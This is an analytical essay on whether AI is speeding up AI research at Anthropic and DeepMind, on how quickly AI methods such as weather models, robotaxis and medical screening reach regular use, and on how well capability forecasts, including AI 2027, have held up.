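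A better test is whether the models themselves improve faster. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team examined Anthropic's internal records on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. It published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

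METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Scores on its main measure, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

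The published evidence that Anthropic sped up is stronger than the published evidence that AI caused it. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR "confidently" ruled out faster growth in training compute. Outsiders cannot check the rest of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff disagreed about some of it.

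### How much faster would researchers have to work?

Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling the pace of researchers, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Cotra took no part in her employer's assessment and did not see the unredacted version. The calculation has three steps:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four while compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so they are improving three times as fast. If methods had contributed more than compute to begin with, the factor would be lower, perhaps 2.5. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the acceleration is itself uncertain.
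2. Better methods come from researchers' work and from compute for experiments. If both matter equally, output grows with the square root of each. Tripling it with the same compute for experiments takes 3² = 9 times as much work, and doubling it takes four times as much.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so researchers need still more help to maintain the new pace.

Cotra's rough answer is a tenfold speed-up, as if each researcher had ten days to work for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelvefold. The agreement offers limited reassurance because people judge their own speed badly. The experienced open-source developers who were 19% slower with AI believed it had made them about 20% faster. The second step also depends heavily on the assumption that work and compute count equally. If work counted for two-thirds and compute for one-third, tripling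 the output would take about five times as much work instead of nine times.

The estimate matters to Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its securities filing, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra believes it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

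### Was it reasoning training arriving late?

The most serious challenge to METR's explanation comes from a comparison between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of brief posts, observes that the acceleration of 2024 was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace of progress roughly doubled, much as OpenAI's had a year earlier. Nobody credited coding agents for the first acceleration, because agents in 2024 were too weak. Perhaps the second was also due to large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic may have adopted later.

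This explanation fits METR's view that other factors contributed in late 2025. It also fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers combined, since an industry that had already sped up in 2024 would show less change in 2025. It fits less well with METR's judgment that AI is the main reason the fast pace continues, which rests on evidence only METR and Anthropic have seen.

One unusually good model may also account for part of the change. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart as a one-off jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. That fits the data quite well, although METR's analysis counts against a jump with no change of slope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that a chart of public models alone could show a step at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Adding the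 newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

If reinforcement learning is responsible for the acceleration, progress should slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the training budget. If AI assistance is responsible, each better model should speed up work on the next, and progress should keep accelerating unless something else becomes scarce. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this loop could be dampened by a shortage of compute for experiments and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work. METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind this finding.

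### Google DeepMind's contrary evidence

Google DeepMind looked for the same effect in its own work and reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

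The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded much more enthusiastic the following month. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article defines the term as AI systems helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve later AI systems, which is a much lower standard than doubling the pace of progress.

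Both statements could be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory may need more help from AI each year just to keep improving at the old rate. Its index would then rise steadily even though AI had become essential. DeepMind's newest models may also have changed things since the October report. That report is still the better evidence, because it compares progress with an earlier trend, while Kavukcuoglu gave a general opinion in an interview about the company's own products.

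The difference between DeepMind and Anthropic may be real, since they use different models and organise their work differently, or the two companies may be measuring progress on different scales. Chan and colleagues propose that companies track how researchers divide their time, how much compute each activity uses, and what share of research spending goes to machines instead of people. If both companies reported these figures in the same way, outsiders could see whether AI had taken over more of the research at Anthropic than at DeepMind.

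## Fast and slow routes to use compared

Some AI methods reach ordinary users within a year of the first convincing result, while others take decades. Almost any technology can look fast or slow if the analyst is free to choose the starting point, so a fair comparison needs the same dating rule for every case:

- The first convincing result is the first public test in which a system matches the best existing method at a recognised task, or completes one that no machine had completed before. The task may be narrower than the eventual product.
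- The first product is the first service of the kind in question that people outside the developer can use for real purposes without the researchers' help.
- Regular use begins when a tenth of the intended users rely on the product as often as the task comes up. That means weekly for a chatbot, every forecast for a hurricane centre and roughly yearly for an eye examination.

Dates in the same row can refer to work by different organisations, because one company often builds the product after another has shown that the method works.

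| Case | First convincing result | First product | Regular use | Months to product | Months from product to regular use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | September 2024, o1-preview | September 2024, o1-preview | August 2025, ChatGPT users | 0 | 11 |
| AI weather forecasting | November 2022, Pangu-Weather | February 2025, Europe's AIFS | June 2025, US National Hurricane Center | 27 | 4 |
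| Transformer chatbots | June 2017, translation records | November 2022, ChatGPT | July 2025, the world's adults | 65 | 32 |
| Automated diabetic eye screening | November 2016, Google's retina study | April 2018, IDx-DR | Not reached by June 2023, the last count | 17 | Over 62 |
| Driverless taxis | October 2005, DARPA desert race | October 2020, Waymo in Phoenix | Not reached by November 2026 | 180 | Over 73 |

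The delay of zero for reasoning models is partly an artefact of counting from publication. OpenAI published its first results on the day it released o1-preview, and its earlier secret work isn't counted. Regular use began with GPT-5's automatic switcher. In the month the switcher launched, Sam Altman reported that 7% of free users and 24% of Plus subscribers were using a reasoning model on a given day, so the weekly share was probably above 10%.

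The lag after release also depends on the threshold chosen. By July 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release, about 700 million people, roughly a tenth of the world's adults, used it every week. It already had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, so a threshold of 1% would shorten the lag to 12 months or less.

### From the Transformer to ChatGPT

The Transformer was in wide use long before ChatGPT. In October 2019, 28 months after Vaswani and colleagues published their paper, Google began using a Transformer called BERT to interpret search queries. ChatGPT, which could hold a useful conversation with anyone about almost anything, came 65 months after the paper.

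More than half of that time went into scaling up. The larger translation model of 2017 took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, took about 3 × 10²³, roughly 14,000 times as much. Engineers had to learn how to train one model across many chips, and someone had to believe that the result would be worth the money. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives scores for GPT-2 and GPT-3 on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-3, with more than 100 times as many parameters, scored 43.9%.

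GPT-3 was still awkward to use. It continued whatever text it received, so it might respond to a question with a list of similar questions. OpenAI dealt with this by training models to follow instructions:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to each new request, and people rank them. A second model learns to predict the rankings.
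3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher with the second.

In January 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The smaller model had fewer parameters than GPT-2, so a developer could probably have built a helpful assistant, though one with limited knowledge, well before 2022. A paper on learning from human preferences had already tested the underlying idea on video games and simulated robots. It appeared on 12 June 2017, the same day as the Transformer paper.

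The rest of the delay came from companies' reluctance to release chatbots. Google described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 but offered no public demonstration, citing problems of safety and bias. It showed a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021 but didn't release that to the general public either. Google opened Bard, which ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, 111 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google's technology can't have changed enough in that time to explain the decision. OpenAI had not hurried either. Altman told Forbes in early 2023 that the company had offered the model behind ChatGPT to software developers for about ten months before it built the chatbot, and that he had expected someone else to build one.

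Companies had reason to be cautious. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 after users got it to post racist messages, and Meta took down a demonstration of Galactica, a model for scientific text, in November 2022 after three days of criticism. When an advertisement for Bard showed it making a mistake about a space telescope, Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Instruction training made such failures less common, so technical progress also reduced the reasons to hold back.

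### AI weather forecasting

Conventional forecasting systems estimate the current state of the atmosphere from millions of observations, then solve equations for how air moves, warms and cools. An AI model starts from the same kind of estimate but uses patterns in past weather to predict what comes next. The standard to beat was the system run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 countries. The model in *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks* (February 2022) generally outperformed the main American system but not the European one. That November, Pangu-Weather, a model from the Chinese company Huawei, beat the European system on many measures when Huawei's developers scored both against a reconstruction of past weather.

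ECMWF then tested Pangu-Weather on its own computers, using the same starting conditions as its conventional system (Ben Bouallègue, Clare and colleagues, 2023, *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting*). For forecasts more than three days ahead, the two systems' typical errors were about the same. However, the AI model's maps lost fine detail, and it predicted the strength of tropical cyclones poorly.

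Developers trained the model to minimise squared errors, which can cause both faults. Suppose a storm will lower the air pressure by 60 units at either place A or place B, with equal probability. A forecast that puts the full drop at A has no error half the time and a squared error of 60² + 60² = 7,200 the other half, for an average of 3,600. A hedged forecast of a 30-unit drop at both places always has a squared error of 30² + 30² = 1,800. The hedged forecast halves the average squared error, but it never shows a storm of the right strength.

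The quick start of AI weather forecasting depended on decades of earlier public investment. The models learned from ERA5, a free, detailed reconstruction of the world's weather that ECMWF produces for the European Union with its physics-based system. In 2022, an AI developer could download more than 40 years of consistent data instead of requesting records from thousands of weather stations.

ECMWF put its own AI model, the AIFS, into operation alongside its conventional system on 25 February 2025, with round-the-clock support (ECMWF, 2025). The AIFS had been available as an experiment for some months while the centre refined it with its users. It was up to 20% more accurate than the conventional system on many measures, including cyclone tracks, and used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. In December 2025, the US weather agency NOAA launched a similar global model, which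 it made by fine-tuning Google DeepMind's GraphCast on NOAA data (Shi, 2026).

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) began using AI models in its operations in late June 2025, according to its operations chief, Dan Brown, in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). In 2026 it added Google DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids, which combine forecasts from several models. That August, *Nature* published the model's results, and Google DeepMind announced in *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) that it was making the model open source. On average, the model's three-day forecasts are as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models.

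Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in the NHC's *Forecast Verification Report*, found that in its first season the model predicted Atlantic storm tracks slightly better than the official forecasts up to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it beat them from two to five days ahead. The official forecasts of storm strength were about as good as the model's in the Atlantic and better at longer range in the Pacific. The comparison leaves out the season's first storms, which came before the model was available.

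The model's lead grew in 2026. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that through 6 September its five-day track forecasts were up to 30% better than the NHC's. The average official five-day error in the Atlantic in 2025 was 162 nautical miles, so a 30% improvement on that would be 49 nautical miles. But the first Atlantic hurricane of 2026 did not form until October, so the September figures probably come mostly from Pacific storms, on which the model had also done best the year before.

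That first hurricane, Isaias, was a good test in the Atlantic. Meszaros (2026) recounts in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that conventional models initially predicted it would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The NHC's blended forecast was better at predicting its strength.

#### Why forecasters could adopt it quickly

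Forecasters learn within days whether a model was right. Every six hours, the NHC issues a forecast for each active storm that covers eight times from 12 hours to five days ahead. In 2025 it issued 538 forecasts across the two basins. These could have contained up to 4,304 separate predictions, but the actual number was lower because some storms died out first. NHC staff send regular feedback to DeepMind, and developers can update an AI model in weeks or months, while conventional models get an update at most once a year. Developers can also test a new version on decades of past weather before anyone relies on it.

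The NHC's specialists already knew how to use models that are sometimes wrong. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett describes 2024 and 2025 as a period of learning and building trust, and says the centre has decades of experience adding new tools. The new model gave specialists one more forecast to weigh, so nobody's job had to change and a specialist could ignore a bad forecast.

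Hogsett also points out that AI and conventional models make different kinds of errors, which makes a combination more valuable. If two forecasts have typical errors of the same size σ, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ × √((1 + ρ)/2)

If the errors of two models have a correlation of 0.9, as they might when the models are similar, averaging their predictions reduces the error by only about 3%. If the correlation is 0.5, the reduction is 13%. A new kind of model can therefore improve the blend even if it is no better than the others on its own.

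Human forecasters still make forecasts more stable. DeepMind's forecasts can jump from one run to the next, and officials can't start and stop an evacuation every six hours. Lowry explains that the NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency. The 2025 storm-track figures from Hogsett's agency do not support his stronger claim that the official forecast is more skilful than any single model.

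### Driverless cars

In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best entrant covered just over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course, and in November 2007 six completed a 60-mile contest on the streets of a disused air base, among other cars and under traffic rules. Measured from the 2007 contest rather than the 2005 race, the lag to the first product is 25 months shorter, but still almost 13 years.

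Google began its driverless car project, now Waymo, in January 2009. In October 2020 it opened rides with nobody at the wheel to the general public in part of Phoenix. Growth was slow at first, then fast. Paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in March 2026 (Oh, *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*), doubling about every six and a half months. By September 2026 the service covered 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

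The stated number of rides has barely moved since. FutureSearch notes that a spokesperson still gave the figure as "over half a million" a week on 17 November, although weekly driverless miles had risen by about half since the second quarter. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) had forecast a million a week by the end of 2026. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* puts the fleet at about 4,000 cars in October, which works out to around 18 rides per car per day. At that rate, a million rides a week would take 8,000 cars, the fleet Waymo reportedly wants by the end of the year.

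Driverless cars are still a long way from regular use by the table's standard. California had about 357,000 driverless rides a week in September. Even if a different person had taken each ride, that would be about 1% of the state's residents.

#### Rare events and cost

A car that drives well for an hour may still be far too dangerous. Roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so a developer needs a very large number of test miles to show that its cars are no worse. If deaths occur at random at a rate λ per mile, the chance of none in m miles is e^(−λm), which falls to 5% when m is about 3/λ. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles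 an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Waymo had driven 171 million miles by the end of 2025. Its fleet now covers 6 million a week, so it could drive another 275 million in about 46 weeks. Only a company that already has permission and passengers can gather evidence at that speed. Developers also keep changing the software, which makes miles driven on earlier versions weaker evidence about the current one.

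Less serious events give faster feedback. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found 201 reported collisions in the third quarter, counting any contact, however minor. That is 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in seven quarters of data.

Cost was the other technical obstacle. Early test cars carried a laser scanner that cost about $75,000, and by 2017 Waymo said it had cut this by 90% by making its own. Operating costs are harder to reduce. According to Hubbard's figures, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no passenger aboard in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. Each passenger mile therefore took 1.92 miles of driving, 13% more than the previous 1.70. Waymo's remote staff also had to help a car about once every 200 miles driven, with or without a passenger.

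#### Permits and crashes

Arizona welcomed driverless cars and asked little of their developers, so the timing of the Phoenix launch depended mainly on when Waymo thought its cars were ready, although the pandemic closed the service for about seven months in 2020. California was stricter. Waymo applied in December 2022 to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour, and the state regulator approved this in August 2023, after city officials complained that driverless cars had blocked fire engines. In mid-August 2026 the regulator allowed Waymo to expand into San Diego, among other places, and Waymo had begun opening the service there by 2 September, which suggests that permits can still be the last obstacle.

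A crash can end a company's programme. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, Waymo's main competitor, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had already hit. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding information about the crash. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The car's behaviour was a technical failure, but Cruise might have kept its permits if it had been more open about the crash. Waymo, which faced the same rules and the same public, increased its rides tenfold in the following years.

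Smaller disruptions also show up in the ride counts. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July. Its California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, 9% below June, and then rose by 24% in September. Hubbard also cites an analysis that attributes low ridership in the summer of 2025 to the Los Angeles protests.

### Medical imaging

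In a 2016 prediction quoted by Narayanan, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" and that AI would obviously do better than them within five years. Ten years later, the United States has a shortage of radiologists. A 2025 study by the Neiman Institute, which researches radiology policy, counted 37,482 radiologists treating Medicare patients in 2023 and projected 47,119 by 2055. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew by 55% between 2016 and 2025. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

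Narayanan argues that the profession's growth does not seem to come from any identified skill at which radiologists outperform AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. Part of the explanation is how radiologists spend their time. A study of three hospitals found that they spent about 36% of it interpreting images, and the rest on work such as supervising scans, talking to other doctors and teaching. If software did all of the interpretation instantly, a radiologist could handle at most about 1.56 times as many patients (1/0.64). Demand for scans could absorb much of that extra capacity.

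#### Many clearances, little use

By July 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration had listed about 1,250 AI-enabled medical devices, more than three-quarters of them for radiology. Most reach the market by a route that requires the manufacturer to show that the device is similar enough to an existing one. The manufacturer usually does not have to show that patients do better with the device.

Insurance claims, by contrast, show little use of medical AI. Wu and colleagues searched billions of American claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for procedures that use AI. Only two procedures had more than 10,000 claims. A test for heart disease had about 67,000, and eye screening for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, had about 15,000. Google researchers had shown in November 2016 that software could detect diabetic retinopathy as well as eye specialists, and in April 2018 the FDA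 authorised IDx-DR, which gives a result without a doctor reading the retinal photographs. About 30 million Americans have a diabetes diagnosis, so even if the search had missed nine claims out of ten, there would have been only one automated examination for every 200 of them in more than five years.

AI that assists a doctor has spread further than AI that works alone. About 30% of American radiologists who answered a 2020 survey said they used AI, as did nearly half of those in a 2024 European survey. These surveys may overstate use, because people interested in AI are more likely to answer them and a radiologist who uses one program for one kind of scan counts as a user. Even so, if the table had a row for assistance, it would probably show regular use within a few years. Similarly, driver-assistance systems in cars were common long before robotaxis.

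#### Payment, liability and evidence

Extra payment can spread a tool that does not work well. From 2002 Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, paid more when radiologists used software that marked suspicious areas on a mammogram. By 2008 radiologists used it for about three-quarters of Medicare screening mammograms. In 2015 Lehman and colleagues compared more than 600,000 mammograms read with and without such software and found that it had not improved accuracy.

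Most newer tools bring in no extra payment, so a hospital has to recover their cost through the time they save. A radiologist who earns $520,000 for 2,000 hours of work costs about $4.30 a minute, so a program that costs $10 per scan has to save more than 2.3 minutes on each one. The FDA authorised automated eye screening in April 2018, but doctors had no dedicated billing code for it until January 2021.

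Legal liability reduces the time that AI saves radiologists. In an experiment published in 2025, mock jurors judged a case in which a radiologist had missed a brain haemorrhage. Almost three-quarters sided with the patient if AI had flagged the haemorrhage, compared with a little over half if the radiologist had used no AI. A careful radiologist will therefore check every flag, including the false ones, and will hesitate to let software dismiss a scan that the radiologist hasn't seen.

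Evidence that patients benefit takes years to collect. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to mammography with or without AI support. With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers and had 44% less reading to do. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screenings. Enrolment ended in 2022, but those results came out only in early 2026. They showed that screening with AI was no worse than screening without it. Sweden normally has two radiologists read each mammogram, so software can replace the second reading. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so American hospitals have less to gain from the same software.

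Laboratory accuracy may also fail to carry over to a clinic. When Google tried its retina software in Thai clinics, the software rejected 21% of the photographs as too poor to assess, often because nurses had taken them in rooms that were too bright. Better cameras or darker rooms would have helped as much as a better model.

### Which delays were technical?

A delay was technical if the stage would have taken just as long with every permission, payment and willing customer in place, and social if it would have taken just as long with a flawless system. If each of these conditions on its own would have shortened the wait, the two causes cannot be separated. The figures below are rough judgments based on these tests.

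| Case | Mostly technical | Mostly social | Cannot be separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer to ChatGPT | 35 months of scaling, to GPT-3 | 10 months before anyone built a public chatbot on the improved model | 20 months of instruction training, while companies restricted chatbots |
| Weather models to the NHC | About 14 months of improving models | Little | About 17 months of testing and building trust |
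| Driverless taxis | About 173 months before the Phoenix launch | 7 months of pandemic closure; 8 months waiting for a San Francisco permit | Most of the time since October 2020 |
| Automated eye screening | Little that stands alone | 33 months from authorisation to a billing code | 17 months of trials and review before authorisation; 29 months of low use after the billing code |

The first entry is the most debatable, because spending on larger models was a choice, and a company that had believed in scale in 2017 could have moved faster. Driverless cars are the clearest case of a technical delay, because Arizona would have allowed a launch years earlier if the cars had been ready.

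Testing accounts for much of the last column. A trial shows whether a system works and also provides evidence to persuade a regulator, an insurer or a forecaster to accept it, so nobody can divide its length between the two purposes. Both take longer when feedback is slow. A hurricane forecast can be checked within five days, but a missed cancer may take two years to appear, and an unusually dangerous situation on the road may never recur in the same form.

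### A selected sample

These are famous cases, and cases usually become famous because something came of them. The resulting bias can be large. Suppose that out of 100 convincing results, 20 lead to a product after three years, 20 after ten years, and 60 never do. Someone who studies only the successes will find an average lag of 6.5 years, but that average would mislead anyone trying to predict what will happen to a new result, because 60 of the 100 never lead to a product. A table of this kind would leave out Uber's driverless car programme, which the company sold in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, and the capsule networks that ran badly on GPUs.

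Recent cases are also biased towards short lags. A method first shown in September 2024 can have reached users by now only if it took less than 27 months, whereas a method from 2005 has had more than 21 years. Reasoning models did reach users quickly, but slower methods from the same year have not reached users yet, so they have no date in the last column. Five rows cannot show whether AI now reaches users faster than it used to.

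## What this implies for forecasting

Most forecasts of AI capability extend a trend. This works well while the trend lasts, but the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows how badly it can fail when the trend changes. Products are harder to forecast because their release and use also depend on decisions that capability scores don't measure.

### A forecast from September 2024

On 24 September 2024 Google released a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that scored 132.7, then the best result for a model that does not reason at length. Epoch AI puts the trend for such models at about 6 points a year. Extending it to 9 June 2026, 1.71 years later, gives

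132.7 + 6 × 1.71 ≈ 143

The best model on that date, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5. At 6 points a year, no model would have reached that score until September 2029.

Lewis argued in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that benchmark scores rank models without showing how far apart they are. This makes an error of 20 points hard to interpret. Comparing dates avoids the problem. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, so models reached the level forecast for June 2026 about 18 months early.

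The calculation unfairly favors the old trend because Epoch AI's slope includes models released as late as February 2025, which a forecaster in September 2024 could not have used. A line through only the record-setting models released by that September rises about 3.6 points a year. The table compares this with other ways of making the forecast.

| Method | Forecast for 9 June 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|
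| Gemini 1.5 Pro's score plus 3.6 points a year | 139 | −24 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro's score plus 6 points a year | 143 | −20 |
| o1-mini's score plus 6 points a year | 147 | −15 |
| Line through the reasoning models that set records up to August 2025 | 162 | Less than 1 |

The third row represents a forecaster who noticed the jump that came with the first reasoning models but expected progress to continue at the old rate. Noticing the jump would have removed only about a fifth of the 20-point error. The rest came from the faster progress that followed, which was not yet visible.

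The last row is the best evidence for trend extrapolation. By August 2025, six reasoning models had set records, and a line through their scores rises by 14 points a year. It predicts Fable 5's score, ten months ahead, to within half a point. All four forecasts use scores that a real forecaster would not have had, since Epoch AI calculated them in 2026 and the index did not exist in 2024. Even so, the same method failed across the break and worked very well after it.

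### Why trends can be smooth when inventions are not

Amodei's argument for a smooth curve works best when progress consists of many small steps. Suppose advances arrive randomly and independently, and each adds the same amount. With an average of 100 advances a year, the yearly total typically varies by about 10 (the square root of 100), or 10%. With an average of four, it varies by about two, or 50%.

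Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gain from better AI methods to just two changes, so steady growth in spending better explains why progress curves are smooth. The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. Developers also move money and staff from methods that no longer produce gains to ones that still do, so progress can stay on trend even as its source changes.

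Time horizons provide a recent test. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, mostly by extending the existing trend. The best model's horizon was then about five hours and had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied slightly under 20 hours. Cotra raised the median to 24 in case growth had sped up, and gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. METR's November figure, measured on a changed set of tasks, came close to the 24-hour forecast.

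### Two slowdowns that have not appeared

Instead of extending a trend, forecasters can try to predict when it will change. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* made a careful attempt in May 2025. OpenAI had trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1, released four months earlier, and Epoch AI interpreted this as compute for reasoning training. Total training compute was growing only about fourfold a year, so compute for reasoning training could not keep growing faster once it made up most of the total.

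Epoch AI estimated that the reasoning training of DeepSeek's R1 used 6 × 10²³ FLOP and that the largest training runs used more than 10²⁶, about 170 times as much. If compute for reasoning training grows tenfold every four months and compute for the largest runs grows fourfold a year, reasoning training would catch up in roughly 11 months. DeepSeek's later figures imply a lower starting point, which would add about three months. Epoch AI expected growth in reasoning compute to slow within a year or so, and thought that progress might slow with it.

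AI capability kept improving at about the same rate. The record ECI score rose by 14.8 points a year between o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year between GPT-5 and Fable 5. No model had beaten Fable 5 in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, but a gap of less than three months was still within the normal range for the trend.

Developers do not publish how much compute they use for reasoning training, so outsiders cannot tell whether that part of the forecast was right. Perhaps growth in this compute did slow, and better data or methods compensated. Epoch AI had mentioned this possibility and stated its conclusion as a conditional. The headline of Requiroso (2025), *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst*, left out the condition and presented a possible slowdown as definite.

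*METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 analysis that predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, used similar reasoning. One of its charts showed the doubling time returning from 3.5 months to seven by the end of 2026. The analysis also allowed for a faster pace, because better models might speed up research. Commenters pointed out that the horizon at 80% success already seemed to be back on its older, slower trend. But in May, METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview doubled the record at that success rate, from about 1.5 hours to 3 hours 6 minutes.

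METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time is evidence against a slowdown in 2026, but the level of the horizon is more ambiguous. It rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 27 hours a year later, which implies a doubling every 4.9 months, between the fast and slow rates. METR's estimate is better evidence because this comparison uses horizons measured on different tasks. The prediction for 2027 is still open.

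Early in 2026, a third forecaster wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) that he had expected progress that year to be a little slower than in 2025 but now expected it to be faster. He had thought that time horizons on easily checked software tasks would be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and now put the ratio at about 20. Predictions of sudden acceleration have failed too, including the eight-hour horizon that some people thought possible by the summer of 2025. So far, even forecasters with good arguments about what drives progress have been poor at predicting when its rate will change.

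### How AI 2027 has fared

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a detailed scenario called *AI 2027*. In it, AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027 at a fictional American company called OpenBrain. The scenario's many dated predictions make it unusually easy to check.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project assessed its own forecast and found that measurable progress in 2025 moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. Averaging all 15 predictions individually gives 75%, but the group preferred to average by category because seven of the predictions concern compute.

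| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading developer is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US developer over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| China brings its AI projects together | Mid-2026 | Apparently not by August 2026 |

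In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the group's estimate to roughly 70–90%. The group had dropped older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been disappointing, so the increase does not necessarily mean that reality was catching up with the scenario. The group considered its prediction about public concern over AI its biggest error, though it suspected that it had chosen a poor survey question to measure that concern.

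The result of an outsider's assessment also depends on which predictions are counted. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) lists 53 predictions and classes 27 (51%) as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Another 22 are still emerging or not yet testable. Among the 31 with a clearer result, the share is 87%, though predictions classed as "on track" can still fail.

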